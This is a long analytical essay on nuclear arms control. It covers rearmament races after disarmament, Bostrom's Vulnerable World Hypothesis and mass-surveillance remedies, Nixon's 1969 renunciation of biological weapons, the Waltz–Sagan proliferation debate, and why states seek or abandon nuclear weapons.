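The incentive also reverses if A can destroy B's plants. Suppose B's rebuilding passes through six stages, and B must stop if it loses every site at any one stage. Each of A's weapons has an even chance of destroying the site it is aimed at, and A fires them all at once, just before B's first weapons are due.

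| Months A needs | Months B needs | B's sites at each stage | Weapons A can fire | Chance that A stops B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 97% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 95% |

With one site at each stage, a single hit anywhere is enough, and all five weapons fail only one time in 32. With four sites at each stage, A's best option is to aim all five weapons at one stage, but they will rarely destroy all four sites there. If the attack fails, A has used up its arsenal on a country that is about to have nuclear weapons.

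Dispersal protects B only while A and B can build weapons at about the same speed. If A can build 25 weapons first, having four sites at each stage is little better for B than having one. The figures also assume that A knows where all of B's sites are, which it might in a world with inspectors.

### Weak links, lost skills and too many racers

In practice, rebuilding programmes have many stages. If the warhead is in one store, the missile in another and the submarine mothballed at a pier, the enemy can attack the warhead reassembly site, the missile store, the port or the transport between them. Ford calls these "showstopper" targets. Inspections would reveal their locations, and Mazarr himself conceded that verification and survival trade off fairly directly, perhaps unavoidably.

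The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz replied that tunnelling is now so effective that states could bury, harden and scatter what they need. That would help, but Ford points out that the whole scattered system would have to keep working together after an attack, including the means of delivering the weapons it produces.

Schell's confidence that nobody can erase the knowledge also looks too strong, because some of it is tacit. In 1989 the United States closed the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of its warheads. It saw no need for more cores at first, but later found that it did need them and set out to make them at Los Alamos. The laboratory delivered the first core in 2003, and it did not pass its quality review until 2007. The government had similar trouble with Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish an old warhead. The agency in charge had kept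 few records of how to make Fogbank, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. The agency struggled to make it again, but had certified new material by 2008.

These delays came in a country that still had thousands of nuclear weapons and well-funded laboratories. They arose partly because the new parts had to match refined designs without nuclear tests and under modern environmental rules. A government in a panic might settle for a cruder bomb and have it much sooner. Still, skills will fade faster in some countries than in others, so if two states could rebuild equally fast on the day they disarmed, one may be able to rebuild much faster than the other twenty years later.

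Countries may not start with an equal ability to rebuild. Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, while the United States tries to preserve the ones it has, so Russia can probably produce many more plutonium cores a year. Mazarr regarded unequal speed as perhaps the most serious problem, and suspected that dictatorships would rebuild faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups can obstruct the work. A slower country could practise rebuilding, but a drill looks much like the start of a real programme, especially to a nervous neighbour during a crisis.

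The number of parties also matters. Two states have one relationship to keep in balance, nine have 36, and forty have 780. Forty is about the number of countries that analysts in the 1990s considered technically able to build nuclear weapons. Brad Roberts, a contributor to Mazarr's volume, warned of "wildfire" proliferation, in which each country prepares to rebuild because the others are preparing. Another contributor, Peter Wilson, asked what American president would restart production over anything but an extraordinary threat, knowing that countries around the world could then decide to do the same. David Kay, a weapons inspector, expected governments to avoid finding violations when the consequences were so grave, and recalled that Allied inspectors had ignored evidence of German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. If Wilson and Kay are right, fear of a rearmament race makes a response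 to cheating less likely and the threat to rebuild less believable.

Ford thinks the literature has neglected a further gap in the argument. A rival's ability to rebuild takes away the gain from cheating only if the cheat wanted an advantage over disarmed rivals. A weak state beside a neighbour with a powerful conventional army may want nuclear weapons to deter that army. Such a state might be content to see everyone else rearm, as long as it ends up with a bomb.

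### Answers to Schelling

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of weapons can do. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but Bollfrass read history as showing that destroying cities does not win wars. Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when they surrounded the Confederate armies. Bollfrass argued that states that had agreed to disarm would have accepted this reasoning and arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. He did not rule out a government rearming in a crisis, but expected it to weigh the consequences first.

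This is a fair answer to the idea that five bombs could force a great power to surrender. It is less convincing against the first item on Schelling's list, because the targets are a few plants and five bombs may be enough. Conventional enforcement also depends on who is cheating. RAND analysts cited by Ford could imagine it against a country like North Korea, but found it very hard to imagine against Russia or China.

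Müller (2017), in *Icon off the mark*, objected that Schelling imagines today's world with the nuclear weapons removed and everything else unchanged. He argued that governments that thought a major war likely enough to need nuclear weapons at short notice would never go to zero, but would stop at 50, 100 or a few hundred weapons. If they did reach zero, it would be by many small steps, with growing trust, stricter inspection and serious efforts to settle their disputes along the way. Müller also doubted that secret preparations would stay secret, because governments would have to guard bomb material closely, experts would have to rehearse, and inspectors with greater powers than today's would be looking for those signs.

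Müller is probably right that deeply hostile states would not disarm completely. But relations can worsen again after disarmament, and a treaty meant to last has to survive that. Müller's reply also does little to support Schell, because he relies on political change to make zero safe. He has argued elsewhere that virtual arsenals are a bad end point for disarmament because they sustain both the expectation of nuclear war and institutions with an interest in preserving the means to fight it.

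Others have tried to show that the race to rebuild would be less dangerous than Schelling feared. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to fire weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford saw no basis for this confidence, since a state with a brief monopoly might have every reason to use it. Bruce Blair suggested that the first weapons to come back on alert would stabilize the rest of the race. That may be true, but it implies that ready weapons are more stabilizing than dismantled ones, which is close to Schelling's view.

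In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) argues that Schelling and his contemporaries often misunderstood surprise attacks and arms races because they read the past too simply. This criticism could apply to the objection's parallel with 1914, since Fearon questions how much the advantage of striking first caused that war. However, the arithmetic of the two states does not depend on 1914, and it gives Schelling's result whenever one side is much faster or the plants are easy to destroy.

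### Conditions that pull against each other

The ability to rebuild should make an arms limit more stable when there are only a few rivals, they need about the same time to rebuild, an attack cannot stop them from rebuilding, and each can see the others start. Immele and Wagner (2009), in *The US nuclear weapon infrastructure and a stable global nuclear weapons regime*, call the goal "infrastructure stability". They ask each state to balance its ability to respond quickly against restraint and openness. By their criteria, the production capacity the United States was planning was generally acceptable, but its large stores of weapon components and its capacity to turn them back into weapons were a potential problem.

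All the conditions are hard to meet at once. Deep tunnels at declared sites would ease the conflict between openness and survival, but many countries could not afford them. Ford sees one advantage in the expense, which is that it might keep the number of serious rebuilders small. Equal rebuilding speed is harder to arrange because it depends on secret designs, military procedures and the experience of a few thousand people, and no treaty could keep all of those equal across countries.

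Missile defences could protect B's plants during the months when only A is armed, and Schell and the strategist Keith Payne favoured them for that reason. But A could also use defences to stop the few weapons B manages to rebuild, so other analysts would ban missile defences. Müller proposed a compromise in which no country could have enough interceptors to stop the combined missiles of all the others. This compromise works only if the other countries are willing to act together.

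Faster production for everyone does not remove the problem. If A and B could both rebuild in a week instead of six months, A would be the only armed state for a month, because B would still need a month to notice. If A's production sped up as much as its preparations, it could build 130 weapons in that month, compared with five at the old rate.

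## The argument that a cheap weapon must be prevented because not everyone can be deterred

A threat to rearm deters only people who care about the consequences. If a weapon becomes cheap enough for a great many people to have, some of them will not care, so governments would have to stop it from spreading.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

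Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the American government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have found the method independently. After losing a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, paid informers and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

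The cost of energy does not rule out cheap bombs. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because their materials are hard to make, and nobody could have known that in 1933.

The hypothesis in the paper's title is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments became far better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

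The more harm one use of a weapon does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough.

### The arithmetic of many holders

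Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He points out that malicious hackers already act on several of these motives, but he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

If N parties hold a weapon and each has a chance p of using it in a given year, then

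chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)^N

(This p is the chance that a holder attacks. In the deterrence inequality, p stood for the chance of punishment.)

| Holders | Chance that each attacks in a year | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% |
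| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

Each of the 100,000 holders in the second row is a hundred times less likely to attack than each of the ten in the first, yet an attack is 63 times more likely. The last two rows show the effect of threats of punishment that dissuade 90% and then 99% of would-be attackers. The probability of an attack returns to its level with ten holders only when 99% are dissuaded, and some would-be attackers may expect to die in the attack anyway.

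The formula assumes that holders decide independently, but the first attack would probably inspire others, so attacks would tend to cluster. Nobody has measured p, the probability that a given holder would attack. N includes only people who could use the weapon, who are far fewer than those who have read about it. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but lacked the tacit knowledge to make its biological weapons work.

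Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to attack, but Bostrom expects little from this. He estimates that halving their number might cut the overall risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed lies somewhere in a range spanning three to six factors of ten, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers moves it by only about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so it makes the difference between disaster and survival in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

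Having many holders also weakens the threat of punishment against people who do fear it, because it makes an attacker harder to identify. Even if investigators cleared 99.9 per cent of 100,000 holders after an attack, a hundred suspects would remain. A hostile government could also hide among the holders and let terrorists take the blame.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that early analysis found the powder nearly indistinguishable in important respects from what the American military had once made. This suggested someone with ties to the former American programme, but a foreign source was still possible, and a government cannot retaliate on such uncertain evidence.

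Bostrom holds that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to be caught. His argument is compatible with the fact that police can question a hundred suspects one after another, and that fear of prison may still deter a criminal.

### Meselson and the anthrax plant

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, came to a related conclusion about states. In the summer of 1963, as a consultant to the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls seeing a building about seven storeys high with fake windows. The colonel showing him round said that it was for making anthrax spores, and that the army wanted them because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear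 ones.

Meselson decided that the last thing the United States should do was introduce a very cheap strategic weapon. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked the interviewer. He thought the country was better off if strategic weapons cost so much that only it could afford them, or failing that, only it and its friends.

This argument does not depend on any new holder being mad or suicidal. Even if every one were as cautious as the Soviet Union, the United States would lose an advantage that its wealth had given it. It would also have paid for the work that helped others catch up, because the first country to develop a weapon has to find out what works, and later ones can learn from its results or hire its scientists. This gives a rich country a reason to prevent cheap weapons, but a poor country with a nuclear-armed neighbour could accept every step of the argument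 and conclude that it needed one.

The interview took place some sixty years after the visit, and Meselson may not have argued exactly this way at the time, but he did say something close to it. According to *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966), a newspaper report, he thought the United States, then spending about $200 million a year on developing chemical and biological weapons, should spread disdain for such research. He also wanted an agreement to limit testing, and thought other countries might be able to detect a test from thousands of miles away. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he wrote that the country's leading position let it restrain or encourage this kind of warfare elsewhere. These statements are about the influence of American example, while the point about price comes from the interview.

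### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its biological research to defence. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to use them first. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), which recorded the decision, ended official use of the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" so that officials would treat the two separately. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes synthesize.

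Nixon's announcement went further than a promise not to use the weapons. *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969), written two months earlier, explains that the protocol prohibits the use of gas and germs in war but allows countries to research, develop and test them. A country could obey it and still find out how to make the weapon more cheaply. To keep a weapon expensive, a leading state has to stop developing it, as the United States did under Nixon.

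But Nixon may have had other reasons. Public protest seems to have started the review. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a study of the programmes in April 1969 because he expected criticism of them to grow. According to Wampler, anger over the Vietnam War was feeding that criticism. In October his science adviser urged Nixon to publicise any decision to stop, to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon evidently liked the idea. The day after the announcement, he had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

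Protest explains why the review took place better than it explains the result. Much of the anger was about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and nerve gas at home, but Nixon conceded much less on chemical weapons than on biological weapons. Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement to praise it, and raised chemical warfare as the remaining problem. According to the White House record of the call, Kissinger answered that he did not expect a major decision on it until the war was over.

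Doubts about military value account for more of the difference. In July 1969 Meselson and the chemist Paul Doty chaired a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and arms-control specialists. Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, sent Kissinger a summary (Slater 1969). The group thought a limited stock of lethal chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had its own, but that biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent. A former ambassador to the United Nations proposed that the United States give up biological weapons unilaterally and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by any other means. Three months later Nixon did much the same. Slater listed the spread of these weapons among the subjects needing more study, but did not give their cheapness as a reason to abandon them.

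*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Nixon ended the army's biological weapons programme just when it had reached fruition after 25 years. By then the army had a research laboratory at Fort Detrick, a testing site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). But the weapons were unpredictable, and they duplicated what nuclear weapons could already do. Biological weapons could therefore be superfluous for the United States and still tempt a country that had no nuclear weapons. Meselson's argument depends on this, since nobody would have to prevent the spread of a weapon that was useless to everyone.

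Diplomacy was one reason Nixon drew the line between biological and chemical weapons. That summer Britain had proposed a treaty that banned biological weapons and left chemical ones for later. In the autumn the American ambassador to the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if its government still had no position, according to the State Department's catalogue of the declassified papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. By supporting the British draft, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, Nixon could take the lead without giving up chemical weapons.

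The decision on toxins had even less to do with cost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. Kissinger's own paper favoured a compromise that banned toxins made by organisms but allowed the same substances if chemists made them. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the country would lose nothing important by treating all toxins as biological weapons. He had added a section on the president's credibility, which centred on a newspaper writer who had asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". (Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas.) Meselson says in the Statecraft interview that Kissinger later told him nothing else in the paper had mattered to the president.

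Meselson was a friend of Kissinger, whose Harvard office had been next to his laboratory, and this no doubt got his papers read. Wampler says they made a case about high risk and limited usefulness. In the telephone call of 25 November, Kissinger said one of them had been valuable because it showed people inside and outside the government working together, which is praise for its political value. Fear of a cheap weapon spreading was probably one consideration among several. It is hard to believe that Nixon would have acted on it without a nuclear arsenal.

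### What prevention would take

In Meselson's approach to prevention, a leading state chooses not to develop the weapon. The state gives up little if it has a substitute, and no one has to monitor compliance. But this prevention is incomplete, because other countries can do the research themselves, as the Soviet Union did in secret after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

Other states also have to believe the renunciation. A Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. The order also allowed work on offensive uses where defence required it. Wampler lists both among the reasons Soviet officials suspected that the American programme had never ended. Restraint by one state can at best delay the day when a weapon becomes cheap, and it does not help once many people can make the weapon.

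Bostrom's remedy for that later world is far more drastic. States would have to be able to stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. As an example of what this could involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the footage and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

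A pandemic that killed billions could start in one careless country, so some authority would also have to be able to make every state police its people. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do this as well as a world government could.

Such a system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 of them each made one attempt, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would let eight through. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight engineered pandemics. To keep the chance of any success below 1 per cent, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

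False alarms would be a problem too. If the software wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse eight million people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom suspects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To stay within that ratio, the software could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in ten thousand, which would still put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

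Bostrom would start with smaller steps, such as vetting staff at some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else. These steps work only while the means of making the weapon are scarce, and he warns that the protection could be partial and temporary.

### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in the technology industry believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but says he has not seen a data series that shows it. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that one person working alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, looked at a historical index of weapon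 lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against the idea that disaster is gradually becoming more likely. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that breaks with the past. No data series on explosives would have predicted the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, whom Nielsen quotes, told colleagues as an expert in explosives that it would never go off. Past trends cannot rule out such a discovery, but they also give no reason to think it is near. Bostrom himself says the case for his remedies is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

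Hanson also worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every imagined catastrophe that more government would have prevented, someone can imagine one that it would cause, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom explains that he says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government because they are well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unnoticed benefits should look for unnoticed harms as well. He adds that existing institutions have handled extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to nanotechnology.

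The known harms are serious, and Bostrom lists several himself. Constant surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters nowhere to hide from an intolerant majority. If a vicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better way was possible. He also concedes that strong control within states could worsen conflict between them, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax and conscript. Efforts to keep a weapon from spreading to too many people could therefore aggravate the older problem of arms races among a few powerful states.

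Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a real danger appears, they may not have time to respond. Countries can take decades to negotiate an agreement even when the stakes are obvious, as nuclear disarmament has shown, and a surveillance system would take many years to build. There might be only days of warning if someone online worked out how to misuse a newly published discovery. He therefore suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

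Bostrom quotes a critic of surveillance who warns that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. He replies that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system, and could limit what each official sees. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic, so it could even lower the risk of tyranny.

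The first reply works better against a rogue official than against a government that has taken over all the independent bodies. An idle surveillance system would let such a government establish a dictatorship in days rather than years. The second reply is stronger, but it assumes that a panicked project would probably come anyway. Bostrom admits that how likely the safeguards are to be achieved in practice is a separate question. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the system increased the risk of totalitarianism.

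Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is reluctant to accept what it implies. For most of his life he assumed what he calls a friendly world, in which no discovery makes ruin nearly inevitable and scientists can explore freely. He now doubts that this principle can always hold. He wants a replacement that keeps most of what liberal institutions provide, and sketches the idea of "provably beneficial surveillance". He also wants markets to reward protective technologies over dangerous ones, for instance through taxes on the harms a technology causes, though he regards the general problem as unsolved.

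Meselson's version is easier to accept, but it assumes that governments will want a strategic weapon once they can afford one. When the Statecraft interviewer asked him whether more countries would have biological weapons without the convention, he called it a very difficult question. He said the obstacle for a country is deciding to have them.

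## The argument that demand, not cost, decides who arms

Most governments that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. If that choice depends mainly on whether they want the weapons, lower costs need not lead many more governments to build them, and those that do may still be cautious enough for deterrence to work.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that without an agreement to end nuclear tests, there might be ten nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. In fact there were six in 1970, counting Israel, and India became the seventh when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France,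 India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was forecasting what would happen without a test ban, and governments signed a partial ban that August. But the ban allowed underground tests, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between his forecast and what happened.

The ability to build a nuclear bomb kept spreading. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) wrote that "many more countries can than do", citing an estimate that more than forty countries could build a bomb when only seven had. By 2010 the State Department's figure was some fifty countries besides the nuclear powers, according to Jonathan Schell's essay *Reaching Zero* in The Nation. These rough counts suggest that about one capable country in six had armed in 1981, and a slightly smaller share in 2010.

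### Waltz's case for slow spread

Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than no spread. He reasoned that governments often go to war because they misjudge the odds, as Britain and France did in 1853 and 1854 when they entered the Crimean War expecting an easy victory. In his view, nobody could make that mistake about a nuclear war, because anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a few cities.

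He did not think this required wise or stable leaders, only leaders who cared about what they could lose. He thought even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya had become careful when foreign punishment threatened their hold on power. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and he asked what government would risk losing so many.

Waltz also thought a small force could deter a large one, because an attacker can rarely be sure of destroying every weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American air force promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not promise to destroy them all. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten weapons would destroy all ten only about one time in three.

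However, two parts of this case depend on the weapon being expensive. Waltz wanted the weapon to spread slowly, so that each new owner and its neighbours had time to adjust, and he warned that rapid spread might be destabilising. He also dismissed the danger of an anonymous attack because no state could be sure of escaping identification, which is reasonable when only nine states could be responsible. A weapon that many countries could build within a year or two would undermine both assumptions, even if every new owner were as cautious as Waltz expected.

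### Sagan's reply from military organisations

The political scientist Scott Sagan answered that large military organisations, rather than governments themselves, handle nuclear weapons, and that these organisations have their own routines, rivalries and interests. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Waltz, first published as a book in 1995, he argues that such organisations may fail to do what deterrence requires even when everyone would lose from a nuclear war.

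One requirement is that a state with a temporary lead does not attack a rival that is catching up. Sagan expects officers to favour such attacks more than civilians do, because they are more likely to think war is inevitable and are trained to take the offensive. General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, was still recommending a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in 1954. President Eisenhower refused, partly because he expected a long conventional war to follow even a successful first strike.

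Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, finds the same pattern in India, where civilians keep the armed forces under strict control. In late 1986 the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, began Brasstacks, an exercise near the Pakistani border with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. The usual explanation of the crisis that followed is that Pakistan mistook the exercise for an invasion. Sagan believes that Sundarji wanted to provoke a response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear plants. His evidence is an account from one of Sundarji's associates and the memoirs of the general who commanded India's western army, both published in 2000. The prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, discussed an attack in January 1987, but an adviser from the defence ministry argued that India had too much to lose, and that view prevailed.

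Deterrence also requires weapons that can survive an attack, and builders can give away their location by habit. Soviet engineers built roads with unusually wide curves so that lorries could deliver long missiles, and American analysts found the silos by looking for the curves. Pakistani road crews later made a similar mistake at a missile base at Sargodha. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. Sagan blames the delay partly on army interests that held back the submarine programme, though technical problems and the Cultural Revolution also slowed the work.

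The last requirement is that nobody fires a weapon by accident. Sagan borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are likely in systems too complex for anyone to foresee every failure and too tightly connected for anyone to stop one in time. During the Cuban crisis, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. On 26 October officers there launched the tenth on a test flight scheduled before the crisis, without considering how it might look to Moscow. Two days later a technician loaded a training tape into a new radar system facing Cuba, and its operators reported a missile about to hit Tampa, Florida.

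In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir near the town of Kargil, and more than a thousand people died in the fighting. The war refutes what a book by Devin Hagerty had called an ironclad law, that nuclear states do not fight each other. But Waltz had claimed only that such wars would be rarer and smaller, and Indian forces did stay on their own side of the line. Sagan replies that India was preparing to escalate, and that Pakistan's generals had planned the operation partly because they thought nuclear weapons made it safe.

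None of these episodes ended in a nuclear explosion, but the absence of a rare event is weak evidence of how likely it is. If a pair of hostile nuclear states has a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one. The chance that five such pairs all do so is only 8 per cent, unless additional weapons make each pair safer, as Waltz believed.

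The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Waltz did not accept that standard. He conceded that a small power might someday use a nuclear weapon, but thought the superpowers would probably stay out of it. He weighed that risk against the conventional wars he thought nuclear weapons would prevent. The argument remains open mainly because nobody can observe how many wars nuclear weapons prevent.

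### Three reasons to want the bomb

Walt Rostow (1964), then head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* in November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test. He complained that American policy wavered between general arms-control proposals and light pressure on individual countries, and he wanted the government to study each country's motives and act on them. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, later sorted the possible motives for building nuclear weapons into three models.

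According to the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons because a rival threatens it and it cannot rely on an ally. On this view, nuclear weapons spread in a chain reaction, with the Soviet Union responding to the United States, China to both, India to China, and Pakistan to India. Sagan objects that historians too often start from a decision to build and work backwards until they find a threat that could have caused it.

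India fits the chain poorly. After the Chinese test, India did not start a crash programme or consistently seek a guarantee from a nuclear power, although American intelligence thought it could test a bomb by the late 1960s. Instead, its politicians and scientists argued for a decade. Prime Minister Shastri opposed a bomb, and the next head of the atomic energy commission cancelled preparations for a test.

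The domestic politics model explains the outcome by who inside the country stood to gain from it. Indira Gandhi approved the May 1974 test after consulting a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Gandhi was facing recession, riots and a railway strike, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that this does not prove her motive, since she never explained her decision to the scientists.

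Under the norms model, governments seek or refuse the bomb because of how it reflects on their country's standing. Sagan uses France as an example of a government that sought it. France began secret weapons research in December 1954, almost two years before the Suez crisis supposedly convinced its leaders that they could not depend on the United States. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European countries faced a comparable Soviet threat but did not build a bomb. French leaders wanted their country to be a great power again, and President de Gaulle saw the bomb as a symbol of independence.

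Forty years later, a similar wish for standing helped lead Ukraine to the opposite choice. It inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept the launch codes for the long-range missiles. Its leaders had first promised to be non-nuclear in 1990, to assert independence from Moscow. By the time they reconsidered, the states newly seeking the bomb were ones like Iraq and North Korea, and joining them would have brought Ukraine no prestige. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, and the last weapons left the country in June 1996. Economic pressure and American money also influenced the decision.

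| Model | Case it explains well | Case it explains poorly | What would reduce demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The Soviet Union after Hiroshima | India, which waited ten years after China's test | A believable promise of protection from a nuclear ally |
| Domestic politics | India's test in 1974 | Ukraine, which disarmed while public support for keeping the weapons was rising | Conditions on aid, civilian control of the military, other work for weapons scientists |
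| Norms | France in the 1950s | Pakistan, which armed after the treaty had made doing so disreputable | Less reliance on nuclear weapons by those who have them, and other routes to prestige |

The remedies conflict because they assume different reasons for allies staying non-nuclear. If allies rely on the United States' promise to use nuclear weapons first if necessary, the United States should keep that promise. But if they abstain because they think such weapons are illegitimate, they learn from that promise that great powers depend on nuclear threats.

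*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of several countries, concludes that politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 give this some support, since a government deciding today whether to give up nuclear weapons would take them into account.

### States that stopped

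Besides Ukraine, two other former Soviet republics, Belarus and Kazakhstan, gave up inherited nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its own. Argentina, Brazil, Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all ended programmes or serious preparations, and Iraq lost its programme after the Gulf War of 1991. These cases total twelve, and lists that also count governments that only looked into the idea have twenty or more.

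South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the government had wanted a deterrent because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975. It built six weapons in the 1980s. De Klerk said the danger had passed by 1989 because Angola had a ceasefire, a 1988 agreement had provided for Namibia's independence, and the Cold War was over.

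The dates do not entirely fit this account. The minister of mines authorised the first research in 1971, and Prime Minister Vorster approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974, a year before the Cubans arrived. South African scientists say the original purpose was blasting for the mining industry. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver.

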